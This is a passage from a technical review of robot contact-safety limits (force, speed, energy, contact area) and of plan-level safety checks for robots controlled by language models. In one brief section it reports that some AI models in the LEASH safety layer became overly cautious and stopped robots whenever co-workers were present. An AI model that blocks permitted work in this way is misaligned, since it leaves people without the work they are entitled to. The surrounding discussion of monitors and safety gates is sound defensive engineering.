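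Most of the possible gain in speed depends on knowing who is near the robot and how it might hit them. If the robot cannot detect which body part it might hit, its speed limit has to be set for the face, and the limit also has to allow for clamping unless that can be ruled out. In the calculation by Zanella and colleagues, these assumptions and that of a constant mass together reduce the permitted speed near a hand to 5% of what the best information would allow. They note that most industrial installations operate with such losses, partly because the perception systems that could avoid them are not yet reliable enough.

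### Limiting energy with a virtual tank

The standard derives its speed limits from the energy a body part can absorb. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, object that converting this energy into a speed requires estimating the robot's effective mass, and that the estimate is often poor. They would limit the energy directly instead. Another advantage is that energy is a single number that does not depend on the direction of a contact or the coordinates an engineer uses.

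They use an energy tank, which is a balance in joules that the controller keeps in software. The controller subtracts the work the motors do to speed up the arm and adds back the energy they remove when they slow it down. The balance must never fall below a set floor. In free motion, the arm's kinetic energy and the balance always add up to the same total, so the arm can never gain more kinetic energy than the difference between the starting balance and the floor.

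Benzi and colleagues simulated a KUKA arm moving near a person whose closest body part was first the chest and later the shoulders. They set the energy limit at 1.6 J for the chest and 2.5 J for the shoulders. The table below traces the account with their settings. The second row is an added intermediate step.

| Moment | Balance (J) | Floor (J) | Arm's kinetic energy (J) | Energy still available (J) |
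|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at rest, chest closest | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Arm speeding up | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Chest limit reached | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Shoulders now closest | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Shoulder limit reached | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

When the energy balance reaches its lower limit, the controller reduces the commanded force but keeps its direction, so the arm stays on course and stops gaining speed. If a person pushes the arm along, the controller deducts that energy too, and once the balance is used up, it adds damping to absorb the push. The controller doesn't need a model of the arm's mass, because it can calculate the work from force and speed.

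The simulated arm moved faster than the standard's speed limits for much of the task while staying within its energy limits, and Benzi and colleagues conclude that the speed limits are too conservative. The energy limits allowed more speed partly because the two kinds of limit were based on different forces. Their energy limit of 1.6 J corresponds to a force of 280 N on the chest, the doubled value for transient contact, but their speed limit of 0.29 m/s corresponds to 140 N. Using 280 N for both would have given a speed limit of 0.58 m/s.

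Their other result is more relevant to separate caps. Late in the task, the arm reached its energy limit of 2.5 J while moving below the speed limit of 0.37 m/s, so a speed cap alone would have let it exceed the energy limit. They attribute this to the arm's posture and to joint movement that does not move the tip. A single object moving at 0.37 m/s would have to weigh 37 kg to carry 2.5 J. Much of the energy must therefore have been in this joint movement, and not all of it would have reached a person struck by the tip.

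A limit on total kinetic energy can therefore be stricter than necessary. *Safety-Critical Control on Lie Groups Using Energy-Augmented Zeroing Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes limiting only the energy of motion in a chosen direction, such as towards a person. Zanella and colleagues note that capping the robot's whole kinetic energy at what the tissue can absorb can also be too cautious, because it treats every body part as clamped.

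Changing the floor is harder when the energy limit falls. If the chest becomes the closest body part again while the arm carries 2.5 J, the arm is suddenly 0.9 J over its limit and has to brake before it reaches the chest. Benzi and colleagues leave a formal proof of safety during such changes, and tests on a real robot, to future work.

### Passivity and the need for a power limit

Engineers first used energy tanks to make robots passive. A passive system cannot give out more energy than it stored at the start plus what it has received since. This is useful because a passive robot remains stable in contact with any passive object, even one nobody has modelled. If a robot is not passive, there is always some passive object that would make the pair unstable.

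A stable robot can still be unsafe, as Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*. An energy tank that starts with a thousand joules makes the robot formally passive, but it does not restrain the controller until it is nearly empty, and before then the robot may release a great deal of energy in a fraction of a second. If the tank starts with too little energy, the robot stops before finishing its task. The right amount depends on the task, and there is no standard way to calculate it.

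Even a small tank can empty quickly. Califano and colleagues give the example of a constant 1 N force accelerating a 1 kg mass, which empties a 1 J tank in 1.4 seconds. A 10 N force would empty it in 0.14 seconds. The mass ends up at 1.4 m/s in both cases, but with the larger force a person has a tenth of the time to pull a hand away. Several groups therefore limit power, the rate at which energy flows, as well as energy. Some add a virtual valve that restricts how fast energy can leave the tank, while others increase the damping.

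Power is force multiplied by speed, so a power limit is also a combined limit. With a limit of 2 W, a robot could push with 20 N at 0.1 m/s but with only 4 N at 0.5 m/s. Such a limit is weak at low speeds, because a robot that presses on a hand without moving delivers no power and has no kinetic energy, however hard it presses.

To deal with sustained pressing, a controller has to count stored energy too. Many robot controllers behave like a spring between where the arm is and where it should be. If a hand is in the way, this virtual spring stretches and the arm pushes harder. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau, 2026) describes a controller that limits the sum of the arm's kinetic energy and the energy in this spring, making the spring softer as the total nears the limit.

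Saqib and colleagues tested this on the right arm of TALOS, a humanoid robot. In one simulation, the arm had to move to a new position with a limit of 1.5 J. An ordinary controller exceeded the limit and took 2.1 seconds, while their controller stayed below it and took 3.2 seconds. On the real robot, a person pushed the arm, and the limit was 0.15 J. The arm reached 0.17 J with the ordinary controller. With theirs, it stayed under the limit, yielded more than twice as far and took almost three times as long to return. This was a gentle test of a single joint, and they acknowledge that a strong enough push can still exceed the limit.

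A limit on stored energy does not by itself limit the force, because the force also depends on the virtual spring's stiffness. With 1 J in the spring, a stiffness of 200 N/m gives a force of 20 N, but a stiffness of 2,000 N/m gives 63 N. To limit squeezing, an engineer has to limit both stiffness and energy.

Combining the limits has proved difficult. Zanella and colleagues describe a recent design that keeps power below one bound and the energy in the tank above another, so that the robot can finish its task. The design cannot enforce tight upper limits on energy and power at once. The total energy stays finite because the system is passive, but the engineer cannot choose the maximum, which makes it hard to show that the robot complies with ISO/TS 15066.

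### The same energy through a needle and a foam ball

The most serious objection to energy limits is that they don't account for shape. Zanella and colleagues, who favour the energy approach, compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle exerts a pressure of more than 1,000 N/cm² and causes sharp pain. The ball spreads the load, which keeps the pressure below 50 N/cm², and causes dull pain or none. Saqib and colleagues also concede that an energy limit does not rule out puncture wounds.

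One could fix this by making the energy limit depend on contact area. Where pressure is the deciding limit, the permitted force is proportional to the area, and the permitted energy is proportional to the square of the force. Halving the area therefore cuts the permitted energy to a quarter. With the standard's values for the back of the hand in a transient contact, the limit is about 0.52 J for a broad surface and about 0.0035 J, or 150 times less, for the tip of the screwdriver in the opening example. The screwdriver figure is rough, since skin under a blade does not behave like the spring in the standard's model, but it is low enough to show that a general cap of one joule would not protect against a screwdriver.

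A combined limit works only if the controller has information about the shape of the contact surface. Zanella and colleagues found no controllers in the literature that actively manage contact area during an interaction. Haddadin's method accounts for shape, but someone or something must still identify the surface that might hit the person.

Researchers have also tried to base energy limits on injury instead of deriving them from force and pressure. In tests on skull bone, the energy needed to fracture it varied less with loading speed than the peak force did, so energy looks like a stable measure. However, most of the data come from cadavers, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which are useful for estimating when bones break but of little use for estimating when a living hand begins to bruise.

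### Enforcing a limit with the least change

Any limit an engineer chooses has to be enforced while another program steers the robot, and a common tool for this is the control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents the general theory as a way to enforce safety with minimal interference. Singletary, Kolathaya and Ames (2020), in *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems*, included kinetic energy in barrier functions that keep an arm away from obstacles. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, used a control barrier function to cap the kinetic energy itself.

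The barrier function measures how much room is left. If K is the arm's kinetic energy and K_max the limit, then

h = K_max − K

and the robot is within its limit as long as h is not negative. The controller could wait until h reaches zero and then brake hard, but it would often be too late. It therefore applies a stricter condition at every moment:

rate at which K rises ≤ γ × h

The constant γ determines how early the controller intervenes. With a limit of 1 J and γ = 10 per second, an arm that has 0.5 J may gain energy at up to 5 W. This maximum rate falls to 1 W at 0.9 J and to zero at 1 J, so the arm approaches the limit more and more slowly.

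A safety filter checks this condition each time the controller issues a command. If the planned motor torques satisfy it, the filter sends them to the robot unchanged. If they don't, the filter calculates the closest torques that do. For example, if the plan would add 3 W when only 1 W is allowed, the filter removes the extra 2 W and changes nothing else.

Califano and colleagues prove that this filter can only take energy out of the robot, as friction would, whatever controller produced the plan. Other barrier functions may add energy, and *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers* (Califano, Zanella and colleagues, 2024) presents some designed to do so. The proof makes the filter attractive for robots with learned controllers, which usually offer only probabilistic guarantees of safety. Engineers can apply the filter without knowing how such a controller works.

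Califano and colleagues tested the filter on a Franka Panda in experiments that included a sudden change of target, a loss of contact with a surface the arm was pressing on, and a person pushing the arm. They found the filter effective and robust, but they also show that if a person adds power it does not account for, the energy can settle above the limit by that power divided by γ. With γ = 10, a steady push of 2 W leaves the arm 0.2 J over the limit. A larger γ reduces the error but makes the filter act later and more abruptly.

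A filter that makes the smallest possible change to each command can still change the robot's path a lot. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) used barrier functions to keep a robot at a safe distance from people, not to limit contact. In a long simulation, a robot with this kind of filter completed 994 rounds of a task, compared with 41 for one with a conventional controller that could only slow or stop it on a fixed path. But the robot with the filter swerved so far to avoid people that, in a real factory, it might have hit other equipment or confused the operator. A second version slowed the robot along its path and restricted how far it could swerve, which reduced the average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm.

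Parma and colleagues' robot brakes as hard as it can if no command satisfies all the constraints. This is sensible before contact but less so afterwards because, as Saqib and colleagues note, a person the robot has pinned against a wall may be unable to get free once it has stopped.

The energy filter also depends on an accurate model of the arm's mass, including whatever the gripper holds. If the robot picks up a 3 kg part that is missing from the model and moves it at half a metre per second, the part carries almost 0.4 J that the filter does not count. The tank of Benzi and colleagues avoids this error because it adds up the work the motors do, a calculation that does not use the mass. If an AI model chooses what to pick up, an engineer using a barrier function has to make sure the load in the filter is updated each time, or assume the heaviest object within reach.

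## The view that an AI-controlled robot needs limits on tasks and outcomes

Limits on force, speed, energy and contact area work the same way whether the robot's arm is holding a sponge or a kettle of boiling water. This is seldom a problem with a fixed program, because an engineer has already assessed the application, but nobody has made that assessment when an AI model picks the task from a spoken request. Supporters of limits on tasks and outcomes want checks on the robot's plans to make up for the missing assessment.

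*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a request to bring hot coffee to someone's daughter. A robot arm could hand over the cup gently enough to pass every contact test and still scald a small child. The paper takes its account of injury from ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk. A hazard, such as a hot surface or a sharp edge, becomes a hazardous situation when a person is exposed to it, and harm may follow. Contact limits reduce the severity of harm, while plan-level checks try to prevent the exposure.

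The coffee example is not a fair test of contact limits, which were never meant to prevent scalds. But mechanical injury also depends on exposure. In the opening example, a rule that kept pointed tools away from hands would have stopped the arm before it touched the technician, whatever its force limit.

### Rules in temporal logic

The most common way to write such a rule is temporal logic, which adds terms like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls it the dominant language for specifying what agents built on language models may do. A rule for the technician's bench could be:

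always (pointed tool in gripper → no hand within 20 cm of it)

A program converts the rule into an automaton, a small diagram of states in which one state means that the plan has broken the rule. The program then predicts the situation after each action in the plan and uses that prediction to update the automaton's state. The table shows these steps for the opening example.

| Planned action | Pointed tool in gripper | Hand within 20 cm | Rule |
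|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the tool rack | No | No | Kept |
| Pick up the screwdriver | Yes | No | Kept |
| Move to the bracket | Yes | Yes | Broken |

The program rejects the plan before the arm moves. An automaton can also track past events, which is necessary for enforcing a rule like "never open the cover until the power is off".

Existing systems get their rules from different sources and apply them at different stages. RoboGuard starts from general safety rules and uses a language model to turn them into formulas for the current scene. If a plan breaks one, RoboGuard looks for a safe plan close to the original. SELP instead uses a model to translate the user's command into logic several times and keeps the version that most of the translations agree on, according to *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026). While the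 plan is being written, SELP blocks any action that would make the formula impossible to satisfy. A third system, the Safety Chip, checks each action when the agent proposes it, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world.

Temporal logic is exact, but translating a rule into it can introduce errors. Taheri and colleagues found that when a model writes the formulas for a long task in one pass, they can be incomplete or wrong, so even a correct proof may concern the wrong rule. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a formally valid plan can miss what the user meant by safe if its assumptions about the surroundings are wrong. It also notes that reasoning in the standard form of temporal logic can require a great deal of computation.

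Ordinary temporal logic also handles only true-or-false statements. A variant, signal temporal logic, can handle measured quantities, so an engineer could use it to write a combined limit, such as a lower force limit whenever the gripper holds a blade. Neither form can express how likely a model is to break a rule, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes this as a poor fit for systems whose output varies between runs.

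### Computing where the robot could go

Reachability analysis calculates every state the robot could enter, given the errors in its sensors and motors, instead of predicting a single path. The check rejects a plan if any of those states is unsafe. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this analysis to robots controlled by language models. The method is appealing because it analyzes the robot's movement, so nobody has to understand how the model chose its command.

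Suppose an arm is to move towards a hand at 100 mm/s for one second (the numbers here are invented). Its starting position is uncertain by 5 mm and its speed by 10 mm/s, so it could end up anywhere from 85 to 115 mm along. The camera measures the hand as 120 mm away, give or take 10 mm. The arm is expected to stop 20 mm short of the hand, but the two ranges overlap between 110 and 115 mm, so the check rejects the move.

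The ranges widen as the plan gets longer. After ten seconds, the same arm's position would be uncertain by 105 mm in either direction. People add to the uncertainty, since a hand can cross a workbench in well under a second. A guarantee that assumes the person keeps still no longer holds once the person reaches for something, but a robot that allows for every movement the person might make will hardly ever move.

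Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, use a much simpler check on a wheeled robot. Before each forward move, a program subtracts the length of the move from the distance to the nearest obstacle in every direction close to the robot's heading. It refuses the move if the result in any of those directions is less than a set margin. With a margin of 100 mm, for example, a move of 300 mm needs 400 mm of clear space. The program treats turning on the spot as inherently safe. This is reasonable for a small robot with nothing in its grip, but a robot holding a screwdriver would sweep the blade through an arc as it turned.

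### SafeGate and its task contracts

Both methods need someone to specify what counts as unsafe. SafeGate, the system that Obi and colleagues built, uses a language model to look for hazards in each new command, and ordinary program logic to decide what to do about them. Its six stages draw on ISO 12100 and on ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots:

1. **Hazard analysis.** A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, what is known about the user, and the robot's abilities. It looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, where "consequential" means that the action leaves something dangerous behind. It does this for the task alone, then with the surroundings added, then with the user added, which makes twelve combinations. It also lists missing information.
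2. **Binding.** The system matches each hazard to a template in a library written by people. A template contains the conditions that would prevent the hazard.
3. **Decision.** Fixed rules reject the command, ask a person about it, or authorise it.
4. **Contract.** For an authorised command, the system combines the conditions from all the matching templates into a task contract and gives it to the planner.
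5. **Plan verification.** A program steps through the finished plan and checks it against the contract. If repeated repairs fail, it rejects the command.
6. **Monitoring.** While the robot works, a monitor checks the contract before and after each action and stops the robot if a condition fails.

SafeGate applies its decision rules in a fixed order. It first rejects any command that creates a severe hazard nothing can prevent, such as a command to throw a knife at someone. Next, it requests help if it cannot determine whether a severe hazard is preventable, if no template covers a hazard, if critical information is missing, or if the model's assessment of a critical hazard is uncertain. It authorises all other commands.

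A contract contains three kinds of condition. For the loose bracket, they might be:

- **Invariant**, which must hold throughout: no hand is within 20 cm of a pointed tool in the gripper.
- **Guard**, which must hold before a particular action: nobody is touching the bracket when the robot starts to push on it.
- **Abort condition**, which stops the robot if it becomes true: a person reaches into the work area.

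This contract would have prevented the injury in the opening example if the camera had detected the hand. But the monitor checks conditions before and after each action, so it could miss a hand that arrives halfway through a push. After stopping the robot, it also blocks every later action, apparently including one that would lift the blade off the hand, so the workplace would still need the release switch that DGUV asks for.

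### How SafeGate performed

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written commands for assistance, navigation and manipulation. They compared SafeGate with SELP and RoboGuard, running all three on the language model GPT-4o. They also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the same commands from a prompt alone.

| Method | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands referred to a person |
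|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt only | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate's advantage is that the robot refers fewer safe commands to a person. GPT-4o alone referred almost half of them, whereas the same model inside SafeGate referred fewer than one in twenty. The zero in the third column is weaker evidence for SafeGate, because both models also achieved it with a prompt alone. That result comes from 100 unsafe commands, so it is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

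SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, such as a request to fetch a bottle without saying what it contains. The correct response in the benchmark is to ask for more information, but SafeGate did so in little more than a quarter of cases. Obi and colleagues accept that its handling of ambiguous commands needs more work.

The comparison with SELP and RoboGuard is also somewhat uneven. SELP checks whether a plan follows the command, on the assumption that the command is safe, so a benchmark full of unsafe commands tests it on something it was not built to do. The SafeGate team also produced the benchmark and the first set of templates, and may have had similar hazards in mind for both.

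The next test used 30 hazardous scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. In ten, the danger came from a combination of individually harmless elements. In another ten, important information was missing, and in the last ten, the action went smoothly but left a danger behind. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. SELP blocked most of the last group but authorised all ten commands with missing information, because it takes its constraints from the wording of the command and cannot detect what the wording leaves out. Every scenario was hazardous, so a system that refused every command would also have blocked all 30.

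Only the trials on a physical robot tested the contracts and the monitor in real conditions. Obi and colleagues report that the templates caught unsafe commands, that the system requested new templates when it needed them, and that the invariants were useful during execution, but they give no counts. The evidence for SafeGate therefore mostly concerns which commands it lets through, and shows little about how reliably it stops a moving arm.

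### Refusing only part of a request

A check that can only accept or refuse a whole command is awkward when the command is mostly harmless but partly dangerous. In one example from Taheri and colleagues, the instruction includes putting an oven mitt on the counter and leaving the oven on with its door open. The RoboGuard system accepted the dangerous part, while the SafePlan system refused the whole instruction, including the part about the mitt.

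Their own system, RuleGraph, starts with six general principles, such as never physically harming anyone and keeping exits clear. A language model turns these into rules for the objects in the room, such as never touching a person while holding a knife. RuleGraph then splits the instruction into parts, discards those that are harmful alone or in combination, and sets a goal from the rest. It writes a separate plan for each relevant rule and merges the plans step by step, checking the result each time, until one plan satisfies all the rules. The planner has to explain how its plan avoids harm, but the model that judges the plan never sees this explanation, so a persuasive explanation can't lead it to approve a dangerous plan.

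In tests on two sets of instructions, RuleGraph let no harmful request succeed. It completed the legitimate part of 98.57% of the tasks on RoboGuard's own benchmark and 83.51% of those in a new set of 97 long instructions that mixed safe and unsafe parts. On the harder set, it therefore failed to finish the safe part of roughly one task in six. This makes the robot less useful, and a company may be tempted to loosen the rules as a result.

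RuleGraph's knife rule is close to the limit needed in the opening example. No motor controller can apply this combined limit by itself, because it depends on what the gripper is holding and who is nearby. But RuleGraph works from a symbolic description of the room in which the knife is already labelled.

### Models as judges of danger

SafeGate and RuleGraph both rely on a language model to recognise danger, so their reliability depends on how well models do this. Google DeepMind tests this ability with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the second version, which tests how well models judge how severe an injury is likely to be in a scene, whether an action would stay within a particular robot's limits, and when a danger is developing in a video.

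*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that every major model of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, the physics and the images together. Google DeepMind's researchers improved on this by training a model to reason before it answered, but they still described the reliability levels in industrial safety standards as a goal for future systems.

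In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that this newer model follows safety instructions and detects people much better than the previous version. In their tests, the model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and let it resume only once the area was clear. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes stopping for people as a key requirement of the standards for collaborative work.

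But Google DeepMind's model card for the same model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury. This ban would seem to cover a factory that relied on the model to stop an otherwise dangerous arm. In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presented a newer model for controlling movement and listed safety among its improvements, but these improvements do not make the model a safety-rated function.

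Models can also be too cautious. *LEASH* (2026) describes a safety layer in which a decision model approves or blocks a robot's behaviour at three gates (task, action and commit). In tests on physical robots, some models became overly cautious when people were present. This is particularly a problem for robots that work beside people, because they can't do their job if they stop whenever they see a co-worker.

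### What a plan-level check can miss

The most basic weakness is that a check covers only the hazards someone has described. Obi and colleagues criticise fixed-rule systems for this, calling them "structurally blind to everything else". SafeGate reduces the problem by having a model suggest hazards and by asking for a new template when none fits. But if the model overlooks a hazard, SafeGate has nothing to match to a template, and its decision rules authorise the command by default.

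A check also depends on correct perception. The commands in SafeGate's benchmark came with written descriptions of the scene, but a working robot has to produce its own from cameras and other sensors. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), points out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact state uncertain. The contact state is critical in the opening example, where a hand resting beside a bracket may look almost the same from above as one trapped under it.

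A check can also come too late to prevent harm. Hansen and Xu tested how well Gemini Robotics ER 2 finds the moment of an important event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The model was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at the reduced speed of 250 mm/s travels 24 cm in that time. The test did not involve stopping for people, so this is only a rough indication, but a check that takes a second to detect a change cannot prevent a contact that begins within that second.

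For the same reasons, a robot's plan may pass checks made without physical testing and still fail when the robot carries it out. *When the World Is the Test Suite* concludes from the reported studies that such checks overstate how often a robot's program is physically correct.

For anyone trying to bound injury, the strongest objection to these checks is that they are not based on measured injury thresholds. The standard's limit of 140 N for a hand may be wrong, but a laboratory can test and correct it. SafeGate grades severity in words, from "negligible" to "critical", and a language model assigns the grade. ASIMOV has a somewhat firmer basis because its scenarios draw on records of real injuries, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). Such records can show that people hurt themselves with screwdrivers, but not how hard a robot may safely press with one. The 20 cm figure in the rule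 for the technician's bench is not based on an experiment either.

### An addition to motor-level limits

Supporters of plan-level checks can accept all of this, because they don't propose removing the limits on force, speed and energy. Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that one stops what another lets through. *ARC* would add certification of the complete system and rules on what a particular robot may do at a particular site, since a good benchmark score doesn't certify the system or establish what the robot may do there.

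This reply is convincing where the motor-level limits already keep contact mild. If a plan-level check overlooks a person standing near a slow, padded arm, the person gets a knock no harder than the force limit allows. The check can therefore be used mainly to catch harms that no force limit addresses, such as the hot coffee.

A task check gives weaker protection where the motor-level limits also have a gap. Suppose a robot receives one unsafe request a week and its check misses 3% of them, a rate that SafeGate's perfect score cannot rule out. An unsafe request would then get through about every eight months. By comparison, a safety-rated function at performance level d fails dangerously less than once in a century of continuous use. If the request that gets through involves the screwdriver, the only protection left is the 50 N force cap, which is more than four times the force the standard's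 pressure limit would allow under that blade.

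## Whether separate caps cover their worst combination

An AI model that chooses its own motions and tools could produce any combination of force, speed, mass and contact area that the caps allow. Separate caps therefore bound harm only if the worst of these combinations is safe.

### The box and its worst corner

Two caps, say on speed and effective mass, mark out a rectangle on a graph. A third cap makes it a box, and mathematicians also call the shape a box when there are four or more caps. Every contact the caps allow is a point in this box.

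Suppose that harm H never falls when the force F, the effective mass M or the speed v rises, and never falls when the contact area A shrinks. If the asterisks mark the caps, then for every permitted contact

H(F, M, v, A) ≤ H(F*, M*, v*, A*)

From any permitted contact, we can raise the force, mass and speed to their caps, one at a time, and then shrink the area to its minimum. No step reduces the harm, and the last one reaches the corner of the box, where every quantity is at its limit. If that corner is safe, so is every other point in the box. This makes separate caps attractive for a robot that an AI model directs, because nobody needs to know how the controller makes its choices.

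The argument needs four conditions:

1. Every quantity that affects harm has a cap.
2. Each cap is on the harmful side. Force, mass and speed need a ceiling, but area needs a floor.
3. Harm is monotone, meaning that it always moves in the same direction as each quantity changes.
4. Someone has tested the corner itself, with all the quantities at their worst values at once.

If it is unsafe for every quantity to be at its limit at once, the caps fail only if the robot can reach that combination. There are some combinations the robot cannot reach, because its mechanics or another limit prevents them.

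The Magdeburg experiments support the third condition for area and duration. A statistical test by Behrens and Pliske confirmed that, at all 28 places, pain began at a lower force with the smaller probe and under slow pressure. The team used only two probes, one metal and one foam, so the results show the direction of the area effect but not how it varies across all areas. Duration also matters, and limits on force, speed, energy and area leave it out.

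### A force cap without a floor on area

A force of 140 N, the standard's limit for a clamped hand, produces 140 N/cm² over one square centimetre, which is below the pressure limit of 190 N/cm² for the back of the hand. Over one square millimetre, the same force produces 14,000 N/cm², more than 70 times the limit. Without a minimum contact area, no permitted combination is the worst, because the pressure keeps growing as the area shrinks.

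An engineer would need to set a minimum contact area of 0.74 cm² to make the worst combination of force and area safe at 140 N. The pressure limit that Behrens and Pliske measured for the palm, 70 N/cm², would raise that minimum to 2 cm².

The installer in the opening example set a minimum contact area, but only for the gripper. When the arm picked up the screwdriver, its contact area fell below that minimum, so it was operating outside the combined limits.

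Contact area needs a minimum but no maximum only if force is also capped. If an engineer capped only pressure, a larger surface would be worse because it could press harder. At 190 N/cm², a surface of 5 cm² could press on a hand with 950 N. BGIA set its force limit to prevent this. Zanella and colleagues overlook the force limit when they suggest that a robot may move twice as fast if its contact area is 2 cm² instead of 1 cm². This follows from the pressure limit, but on the back of the hand the force limit is stricter above 0.74 cm², so more area beyond that doesn't allow more speed.

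### A speed cap without a cap on mass

The contact formula shows what happens when a robot has a speed cap but no cap on mass. The table applies the formula to a hand at 0.25 m/s, the most common speed cap. The heaviest robot in the table is a KUKA KR500, an industrial arm that weighs more than two tonnes.

| Robot's effective mass | Kinetic energy | Peak force, clamped hand | Peak force, free hand |
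|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 kg | 0.17 J | 161 N | 50 N |
| 20 kg | 0.63 J | 306 N | 52 N |
| 1,870 kg | 58 J | 2,960 N | 53 N |

The standard allows 140 N for sustained pressure on a hand and 280 N for a brief impact, which correspond to 0.13 J and 0.52 J in the tissue. On a clamped hand, the lightest robot exceeds the sustained limit but not the impact limit, and the 20 kg robot exceeds both. The formula gives a compression of 39 mm for the KR500, which is more than most hands are thick, so the formula no longer applies and the robot would crush the hand.

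A free hand is so light that even the heaviest robot pushes it aside with about 53 N. The same speed cap can therefore leave a wide safety margin or be far too lax, depending on whether the hand can move away.

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, found the same pattern for the head. They drove industrial robots into a simplified crash-test dummy head and calculated the head injury criterion, an index from car safety. The KR500's values barely differed from those for a robot with an effective mass of 67 kg. In simulated impacts at 2 m/s on an upper jaw that could not move away, a lightweight arm produced 1,200 N and the KR500 produced 23,600 N. Both would have broken the bone, which breaks at about 660 N, but the heavier robot's force was almost twenty times as high.

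### Quantities that have no worst end

Harm increases with speed, so an analyst can take the speed cap as the worst case. An arm's posture affects how hard it can push, but postures have no scale from harmless to harmful, so the analyst has to search all of them for the worst one.

Haddadin and colleagues ran such a search for a lightweight arm clamping a head. The caps limit the torque of each joint. The allowed torques form a box, and each corner corresponds to a force at the tip of the arm. But the conversion from torque to force changes with posture, and as the arm straightens, the largest possible force rises towards infinity.

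A person straightening a bent knee to push a heavy cupboard uses the same effect. The force an arm exerts along the line from shoulder to tip is the elbow torque divided by the elbow's distance from that line. If the elbow torque is capped at 50 newton-metres (an invented figure), the arm can push with 200 N at a distance of 25 cm, 1,000 N at 5 cm and 5,000 N at 1 cm without exceeding the cap.

In their calculation, the arm could break a clamped upper jaw if contact began more than 27 cm before the arm was fully extended. If the arm stopped as soon as it detected a contact torque of 5% of the maximum, the dangerous region shrank to about the last 2 cm. They recommend keeping the arm out of this region, which they say would hardly restrict its normal work. An engineer can therefore fix this box by also limiting how far the arm extends.

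A cap on the robot's weight has a similar weakness, because the effective mass of an arm near full extension can exceed the total mass of its moving parts.

### Caps that interact

The fourth condition is easy to neglect because an engineer may test each cap with the others at moderate values and find that they all pass.

Suppose a robot may push with up to 140 N and carry up to 0.52 J of kinetic energy, which are the standard's limits for a hand. The force reaches 140 N if the arm presses slowly, and 280 N if it strikes a clamped hand with its motors idle. But the contact formula behind the second figure assumes that no outside force acts during the collision. A robot's motors may keep pushing, which could raise the force above 280 N.

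At the greatest compression x, the tissue has taken up the kinetic energy E as well as the work of the motors, F × x. With stiffness k, this gives

½ × k × x² = E + F × x

and the peak force, k × x, is

peak force = F + √(F² + 2kE)

With caps of 140 N and 0.52 J, the peak force is about 450 N, over 60% more than the impact limit, although the robot never exceeds either cap. A robot that detects the contact quickly and stops pushing would stay closer to 280 N. This works better against soft tissue than bone. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that no collision detection is fast enough to lower the peak of a fast, rigid impact.

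Caps can also help by interacting. Kinetic energy depends on mass and speed, so an energy cap excludes part of the box. With a mass cap of 20 kg and a speed cap of 0.25 m/s, a robot at the corner, where both are at their maximum, has 0.63 J. An energy cap of 0.5 J excludes this corner. A robot with an effective mass of 20 kg may then move at no more than 0.22 m/s, and one moving at 0.25 m/s may have an effective mass of no more than 16 kg. Testing the original corner would be needlessly strict.

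A force cap is similarly ambiguous. A cap on only the motors' push is independent of speed but does not cover impacts. A cap on the force on the person in every contact covers impacts but also implies a speed limit. To keep the force on a clamped hand below 140 N, a robot with an effective mass of 5.5 kg must stay below 0.22 m/s, and one with an effective mass of 20 kg must stay below 0.11 m/s. This second kind of cap is therefore a combined limit, even if the data sheet lists it as a single number.

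### The 2006 rule

The 2006 edition of ISO 10218-1 shows how simple caps can go wrong. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, describe its rule for people and robots working together. At least one of three conditions had to hold at all times:

- the tip of the arm moves at no more than 0.25 m/s
- the maximum dynamic power is no more than 80 W
- the maximum static force is no more than 150 N

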